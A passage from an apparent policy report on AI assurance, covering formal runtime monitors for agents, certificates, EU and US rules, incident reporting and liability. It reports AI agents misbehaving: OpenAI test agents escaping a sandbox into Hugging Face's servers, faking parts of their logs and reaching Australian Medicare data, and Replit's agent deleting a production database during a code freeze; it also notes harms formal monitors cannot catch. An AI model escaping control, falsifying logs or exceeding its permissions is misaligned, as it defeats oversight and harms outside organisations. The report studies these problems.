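The comparison favours Tether because the team had refined its policy using runs from these benchmarks, so Tether could perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. The results also cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The proofs apply to the actions Tether infers, but the team could only test whether it infers them correctly. These tests revealed bugs, which the team fixed.

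Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files and seven involved undeclared websites. A company might want to block those 57 runs anyway. In the other 17, Tether overestimated what the agent had learned, for example when a search command opened every file on the computer, including secret ones. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would mean about 47 false blocks for every correct one. Asking the user to decide would be less disruptive than blocking the work, but users who are asked too often may approve requests without reading them.

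Sistla and colleagues judge that no formal monitor could handle 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other, because checking those runs requires understanding the content of the agent's work. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program could add a harmful line without breaking any rule about files or networks. A rule could have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a production database during a code freeze, but nobody can write "act as the user intended" as a formal rule. Tether can block background processes and all database access, which it cannot yet trace in detail, but many useful agents need them.

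Checking an action can be fast. *NOMOS* checks an action in microseconds without calling a language model, whereas Tether's tracing noticeably slowed its team's experiments. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks before an action could also raise the share of tasks that agents completed, because the checks prevented unnoticed database errors that would have made a task impossible to finish.

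Writing the rules may take more effort than running them. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop. They used a language model to draft and revise their own policy, and FORGE can translate plain-language instructions into Datalog. These tools save work, but people still have to check the result.

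## What does a certificate say about a system that keeps changing?

A buyer such as the invented hospital can't repeat all the tests, audits and proofs described so far, so it may rely on a certificate, which is an assessor's statement that something met a set of requirements. How much the hospital can learn from the certificate depends on what the assessor examined and what has changed since.

### Organisation, product or performance

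Some certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for this, such as who is responsible for the AI and how staff assess risks. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for any product. The triage system's provider could hold a valid certificate while its model sends one urgent patient in five to the slow queue, as long as the provider follows sound procedures for finding and handling such problems.

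The EU's AI Act requires more than this. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. In a July webinar, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) compared the article with ISO/IEC 42001. The article calls for design checks and validation of each AI system, while the standard sets requirements for processes and lets the organisation choose its controls.

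Other certificates cover whether a product complies with the law. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before placing it on the market. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, the provider assesses its own system. A provider of high-risk biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. For AI in medical devices and some other regulated products, the assessment is part of the product's existing approval process, and the hospital's system might well count as a medical device.

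A third kind of assessment measures performance. In October 2026, BSI launched separate schemes for assessing performance, legal conformity and how well a provider manages a single product's risks. It was already certifying organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

| BSI scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
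|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model and its data | Preparation for legal certification |
| Applications built on large language models | Measured qualities such as correct answers, consistency with facts and toxicity | An evaluation of strengths and weaknesses |
| Risk management for one product | How well the provider identifies and controls the product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

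A good result in one scheme implies little about the others. An airline could manage its chatbot's risks carefully and the chatbot could still misstate the fare rules. A chatbot that answers fare questions correctly might break the law in some other way. The performance test comes closest to examining what passengers use, because it covers the finished application, with the airline's own instructions, data and filters. But its results describe the version BSI tested, and the airline could rewrite the instructions the following week.

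The word "certification" needs care. BSI's web page *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "Accredited CE certification"; the CE mark shows that a product meets EU law. BSI obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council in March (BSI, 2026). This means that the council considers BSI competent, but BSI can issue the legal certificate only if it is also designated as a notified body. It was still seeking designation in October, so it launched the biometric scheme as a pilot. These distinctions matter because buyers may trust a certificate for more than it covers. In a survey that BSI cites, 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

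A single scheme can also combine different kinds of evidence. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. Applicants submit documents, evidence about their processes and the results of technical tests, for which the team identified 95 possible methods. So far, the scheme has 36 objectives for reliability but only two for safety. Some objectives let applicants set their own standard of performance. Under one, the applicant must define suitable performance metrics, state the expected performance and justify the choice. The triage provider could meet this objective with an average over all urgent patients, which would conceal how the system treats people over 75.

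### Which changes need a new assessment?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

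Suppose the triage provider retrains its model on data from older patients. If the original documents describe this retraining and its limits, the provider can go ahead. Otherwise, it has to judge whether the new model affects compliance. It has an incentive to decide that the change is minor, because a new assessment takes time and money.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. For the triage system, the plan would work as follows.

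1. The provider describes the changes it intends to make. It might plan to retrain the model each year on recent patients, with the same inputs and the same purpose.
2. It writes a protocol for making and testing each change. The protocol covers where the data will come from, how retraining will work, which results are good enough and how users will learn of the update. It might require the new model to send at least 90 in 100 urgent patients to the fast queue, both overall and among people over 75.
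3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes. A model that is better at finding urgent patients might also fill the fast queue with people who could wait.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the provider retrains the model, it follows the protocol and keeps records. If the model passes, the provider can release it without asking the FDA again.
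6. If the model fails, the provider cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan, such as extending the system to children, needs a new submission.

Such a plan could shorten the time to correction considerably, because the manufacturer would not have to wait for another review before repairing the model. But the FDA would approve the method before anyone had seen its results, and the manufacturer would run the tests. If the test data included too few older patients without a fever, every new version could pass and still miss these patients.

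Both sets of rules require a new assessment only if the provider changes the system. In the hospital, the patients changed but the model did not, so neither the AI Act nor the FDA's procedure for changes would require one. The provider may have other duties to monitor the system, but the certificate would stay valid.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act keep a similar gap for older systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to systems in service before the postponed deadlines only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the position of public authorities is less clear. A provider could therefore keep an older system outside these rules by not making significant changes to its design.

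Certificates that expire sooner would help somewhat. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, notes that constantly changing products are hard to certify and that a more detailed certificate may hold for less time. A measured detection rate may be out of date within weeks, whereas a general statement about management can remain true for years.

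### A certificate that depends on live measurements

ETSI (2026), one of three European standards bodies officially recognised by the EU, argued in January that auditing AI systems at a single point in time is no longer enough. Its technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes an alternative procedure that uses measurements on the running system to keep a product's conformity status up to date.

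The provider first lists the applicable requirements from laws, standards, its own policies or customers. It then translates them into metrics and thresholds that a computer can check, and interested parties review this translation before the assessments begin. Each assessment cycle collects evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds, and reports any breaches along with the current status. A cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or because the data have drifted or performance has fallen. The hospital's new patients could therefore trigger one even though nobody had changed the model. If the provider makes a repair, the next cycle checks whether it worked.

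The provider can use the results for a self-assessment or give an outside assessor access to them. For certification, ETSI describes a "living certificate", where the certifier's computers read the evidence continuously and may renew or revoke the certificate automatically.

Setting the threshold for revocation is hard because a weekly check can fail a sound system by chance or miss a small decline. Suppose the certifier checks each week whether the system sent at least 90 of about 100 urgent patients to the fast queue. A sound system with a true rate of 92 per cent would fall short by chance in about one week in six, or nine times a year. If the certifier revoked the certificate only below 85, a sound system would lose it about once in three years, and the check would have an 87 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 80 per cent in the first week. But a system whose true rate had slipped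 to 88 per cent, which breaches its specification, would score below 85 in only about one week in seven. Adding up results over many weeks, as an error chart does, would detect the smaller fall more reliably but more slowly.

The evidence is a more serious weakness, because the provider defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics, runs the measurements and is liable for their integrity. The certifier is liable for applying the agreed rules correctly. At the hospital, the provider does not have the patients' outcomes, so it might choose a metric it can calculate alone, such as how often the model agrees with nurses' original decisions on old charts. The certificate's status would then remain valid however often the computers checked it. Independent assessors can question the choice of metric, and Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* points out that the records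 also name the people responsible for each system's risks, but both safeguards help only if somebody notices that the metric is the wrong one.

No public record appears to exist of a certifier issuing or withdrawing a certificate under TS 104 008. The specification contains worked examples on leaks of personal data and on drift in demand forecasts, but its automatic revocation has not been tested in public. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment, but it presents the method as a good way to meet the Act's aims and expects that future standards will probably call for something similar.

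### Europe's unfinished standards

Certifiers also need agreed requirements to assess against. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026) says this standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two bodies that wrote the standard, says it covers the quality management systems of organisations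 that provide AI. Providers can therefore use a cited standard to show that they manage their work properly, but not yet to show that a system is accurate or robust.

Without the remaining standards, makers of high-risk biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment, so they need a notified body. As of October, neither BSI nor its competitor DEKRA had announced that an authority had designated it as one. The rules apply from December 2027.

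The process for writing the standards has also attracted criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. International guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems is also unfinished. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, is a draft that was open for comment until 3 November.

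### What approval predicts

Medical devices offer some evidence on how approved AI products fare, because the FDA publishes both authorisations and recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, research letter in JAMA Health Forum) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. The most common reason, in 109 cases, was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

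About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls were probably caused more by flaws that the review missed than by slow drift, although many of the devices were too recent to have had a late recall. The recalls were also concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning tests of performance on patients or their data. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which often requires no new trial on patients.

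The link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but it does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of recalls, possibly because their products are more widely used and more people can notice faults. A faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The study has no comparison group of unapproved devices, so it cannot show how many faults the FDA's review kept off the market.

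### Sound paperwork, fraudulent product

An organisation can hold a certificate for its procedures while selling a dangerous product, as the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Its approved design used medical-grade silicone, but the company filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010.

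PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had approved the design documents and the quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It did not have any implants tested or inspect PIP's business records, which could have revealed what silicone PIP was buying.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. A notified body was unlikely to find such evidence if it examined only what the manufacturer showed it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced visits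 at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

An AI provider could do something similar by submitting one model for assessment and serving a cheaper one. It could do this without intending fraud, since its engineers may think that quantising a model to save money is harmless. A certifier could check for this by testing the answers that customers receive, as Gao and colleagues did for less than a dollar per endpoint. It could run such a test every day without warning, which is far easier than taking implants from a factory to test.

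### A certified aircraft whose function changed

The Boeing 737 MAX case involved no such swap. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The new design included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving a surface on its tail.

At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed readings from two types of sensor and could move the surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing still assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the certification documents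 given to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented the crashes. The assumptions about sensors and pilots were wrong, and nobody had properly revisited them after MCAS was made more powerful.

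The same thing could happen to an AI agent. A company might assess an agent that only drafts payments for a person to approve, and later let it send small payments itself. Each change may look minor to the team that makes it, and the assessment documents may still describe a product in which a person checks every payment. Under the AI Act, the provider is usually the first to judge whether such a change is substantial. An assessor who hears only about the changes the provider considers important is in much the same position as the FAA.

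### The case for aviation's approach

Aviation is nevertheless a strong argument for certification. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that passengers worldwide faced a one in 13.7 million risk of death per boarding in 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

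Certification is only one reason flying became safer. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved, and nobody can separate their effects neatly. Aviation authorities do not treat a certificate as final. Airlines and crews report incidents, independent investigators examine crashes, and regulators can order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type. This lets regulators correct mistakes in the original certification.

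Correction after certification worked imperfectly with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

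Aviation's system also depends on conditions that many AI products lack. Airlines record which parts and software each aircraft carries, so a regulator can identify every aircraft with a given fault. Abraham and Bucknall found no AI provider that lets outsiders link an answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Investigators also know when an aircraft has crashed, but the feverless 84-year-old in the slow queue may look like any other patient who got worse while waiting.

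## Who must look for deviation, report it and answer for it?

The hypothetical hospital's triage system could fail older patients for months if nobody has the job of comparing its scores with the patients' outcomes. New laws assign parts of this job to providers and deployers, and require reports when a system does serious harm. Liability rules let injured people claim compensation, which gives companies a financial reason to find faults early.

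### Duties by actor

The main duties come from the EU's AI Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Plan and carry out post-market monitoring throughout the system's life | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months; if it may be dangerous, stop using it and tell the provider and the authority | Same |
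| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements, and tell deployers | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 2 days (serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law), 10 days (a death) or 15 days (other cases) | Same |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
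| RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | January 2027 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

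Article 72 would require the provider of the hospital's triage system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs, including data from the hospital. Article 26 would require the hospital to monitor the system and pass on what it finds. Together, these duties could combine the scores and outcomes that the two organisations hold separately. But Article 72 does not set how often the provider must compare them, or how small a fall in performance it must be able to detect.

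Suppose the 84-year-old without a fever dies after hours in the slow queue. The hospital would have to inform the provider immediately. Once the provider suspected that the system had contributed to her death, it would have to report the death to the authority within 10 days of either organisation becoming aware of the incident. It could send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The provider would also have to investigate. It would have to tell the authority before changing the system in any way that might affect a later inquiry into the cause, because a quick repair could destroy the evidence. If the system were a medical device, most such reports would instead go through the existing reporting procedure for devices, which has similar deadlines.

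These deadlines do not limit how long a deviation can go unnoticed. A provider that took five months to learn of the first death and nine days to report it would still have met the deadline.

The two American laws would not apply to the triage provider, because they cover only developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power. In California, the largest of these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are normally due every three months, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

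New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports in New York must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

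According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and lets the government check their claims. The report warns that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The public may learn even less, because developers report incidents to the state rather than the public. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, the state's reports on these incidents must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

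### What the definitions leave out

Whether anyone must report an event depends on how the law defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions with those that incident databases use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

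The hospital would therefore seldom have to report a near miss. If a nurse notices that the 84-year-old looks unwell and moves her to the fast queue in time, the patient comes to no harm, although the system made the same mistake as in the fatal case. Suppose the system misplaces 20 urgent patients a week and one in 100 of them suffers serious harm. A rule that covers only serious harm would then produce about one report every five weeks, even if staff recognised every case. A register of near misses could contain many cases after the first week, and staff might notice that most involved people over 75 without a fever.

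Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The aviation regulator encourages reporting by generally not penalising people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. By contrast, an AI company that reports a near miss gets bad publicity and perhaps an investigation.

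It is also unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures with one cause are a single incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people or deployments. At the hospital, 20 separate reports might look like ordinary misjudgements, whereas a single report of 20 cases would suggest a problem with the model.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

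- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. New York has adopted the same definition.

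In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been injured, so the third kind of event in the state's definition did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

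The exclusion may be narrower than that. It covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone could therefore argue that the attack was the fourth kind of event, but they would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers are the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and this case shows that the wording gives them considerable discretion.

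Opinions differ on whether the threshold should change. The emergency services office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

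### Liability as an incentive

Reporting laws set out what a company must do after it notices a problem, and liability can give it a reason to look for one. Suppose that matching scores with outcomes every week would cost the triage provider 40,000 euros a year and prevent four serious injuries, each worth 100,000 euros in damages. If only one injured patient in 20 wins a claim, monitoring saves the provider an average of 20,000 euros a year in damages, which is less than it costs. If one in four wins, it saves an average of 100,000 euros, which is more than it costs. The provider's incentive to monitor therefore depends heavily on how easily patients can prove their claims.

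The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation from manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Even that can be hard to prove about an AI system, because the company holds most of the evidence. Suppose the 84-year-old survives with lasting injuries and sues the provider. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results by age, while protecting trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the system was defective. The court must also presume this if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary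 use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can try to rebut each presumption.

The directive also deals with systems that change after sale. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it also considers how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If the triage model learned to make errors from the ward's data, the provider could not avoid liability just by showing that the model was sound on the day of sale.

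Many AI failures fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It would not help the Air Canada passenger, who lost only money, or a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and others who supply the product. A patient who blames the hospital for using the system badly would normally rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI users and providers easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

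Liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults, because a record of a fault may become evidence against it. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a provider that never compared scores with outcomes would have no comparison to disclose. The AI Act's monitoring duty should reduce this incentive not to look, but only once the duty applies.

Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law, which follows rules from 1985. The 1985 rules also continue to govern products that were on the market before the deadline, unless someone later modifies those products substantially.

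### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the hospital also gives discharged patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. A software vendor built it on a large language model rented through a cloud host. The host quantises the model to save money, and the chatbot's answers about doses become slightly less reliable. The developer's original model still passes its tests, the host's servers are running normally, the vendor has changed nothing, and the hospital has received only a few complaints. Each organisation can honestly report that its own part is working.

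Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, using the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can no longer see who else is involved or what they are doing. The hospital may know the vendor but not the host, and the developer may not know that any hospital uses its model. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar point about detecting incidents, since the signs may be spread across developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on their models.

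The law deals with parts of this problem. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several liable companies, which can then argue among themselves over who should pay. This helps the patient after an injury but does not give any company a view of the whole system beforehand.

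Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was at fault,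 but investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) found the same weakness in government policy. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to use flawed systems and letting them blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that their plan for human oversight works before they rely on it.

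The AI Act covers only part of this proposal. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and providers must design systems that people can override and whose limits they can understand. But the Act does not require deployers to measure how often overseers catch mistakes. The hospital could measure this by giving nurses old charts with the model's scores, including some from urgent patients whom the model had scored wrongly. If the nurses corrected only a quarter of these errors, it would be unfair to blame a nurse on a busy ward for missing one.

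### What 480 public incidents can show

Several of these duties have not yet taken effect, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of similar practices in past failures. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant.

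A program then searched the reports and other data on each incident for evidence of practices required or recommended by the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. For example, it counted words about recalls or shutdowns as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

In its results, published in May 2026, the program found no evidence for 77.1 per cent of incidents that the post-market monitoring required by Article 72 had taken place. Only 24 incidents, or 5.0 per cent, came to light through an organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The program rated 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of those detected by outsiders.

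A provider may have complied with the law even if no public evidence shows it. For example, a news report about a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match may not mention whether the provider had a monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, but they do not apply it consistently when they classify incidents. Where they found no sign of monitoring under the AI Act, they usually classed the incident as non-compliant. Where they found no sign of safeguards under data protection law, they usually classed the evidence as insufficient. They did so for 92.2 per cent of the 219 incidents that data protection law covered.

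None of the 480 incidents could have legally breached Article 72, because it did not yet apply to any system when the study appeared. Many happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The percentages for Article 72 also cover all 480 incidents, although the duty applies only to high-risk systems on the EU market. The 77.1 per cent is therefore best read as the share of incidents in which public reports gave no sign of monitoring, whether or not anyone had a duty to do it.

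The contrast between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program judged monitoring partly by how an incident was detected. An incident detected by internal monitoring was therefore likely to count as compliant. The study reports that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the method of counting may have partly created it. The gap under the voluntary framework was smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent, and may be a better guide, although that framework also includes monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues add that organisations with internal monitoring may simply be better run in other ways.

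The 5.0 per cent figure may understate the share of faults that company monitors find, because the database contains only failures that became public, and a company that finds and repairs a fault has little reason to publicise it. Suppose company monitors find 600 of 1,000 faults but only 12 of these become public, while outsiders find the other 400 and 228 of these become public. Monitors would then account for 5 per cent of the public faults, although they had found 60 per cent of all faults. In Microsoft's internal records, which also included incidents that never became public, monitors detected most of the generative AI incidents.

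Nobody has yet checked the program's coding against expert judgements either. For example, a search for words about monitoring could match a sentence in which a company refuses to say whether it monitored a system. Mumtaz and colleagues also call the failures "systemic" partly because 47 incidents counted as non-compliant under two or more sets of rules, but those are only 9.8 per cent of the total.

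The study is more convincing about how little outsiders can learn about incidents. Even after an incident is public, reports seldom reveal whether anyone was monitoring the system, who was responsible for it or whether the company told an authority. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard reporting template, which would make incidents easier to compare. If the template included a field for how and when someone first noticed the problem, researchers could measure detection directly instead of guessing from news reports.

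### When the victim is in another country

Two cases from 2026 bear on whether companies have to answer for what their systems do to others. Both involve models that OpenAI was testing rather than products customers were using, but the models reached organisations that had no part in the tests.

The first concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The systems they reached included a Medicare portal, and OpenAI told Australia only after a delay.

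Poor detection can cause part of such a delay. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI and others identified several similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face in July, including attacks on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. If the Medicare access was one of these, OpenAI could not have warned Australia before mid-July. Any delay after the discovery came from choice or procedure.

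None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the report would go to California. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems generally do not cover testing before a product goes on the market. Australian privacy law requires organisations to notify people about serious data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that anyone has accessed it.

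A simple rule would close much of this gap by requiring a developer whose agents enter an outside system without permission to notify the system's owner within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion. The owner could then change its passwords, check what the agents had copied and decide whom to tell. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would help with discovery, but the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring and does not mention notifying the victim.

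### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

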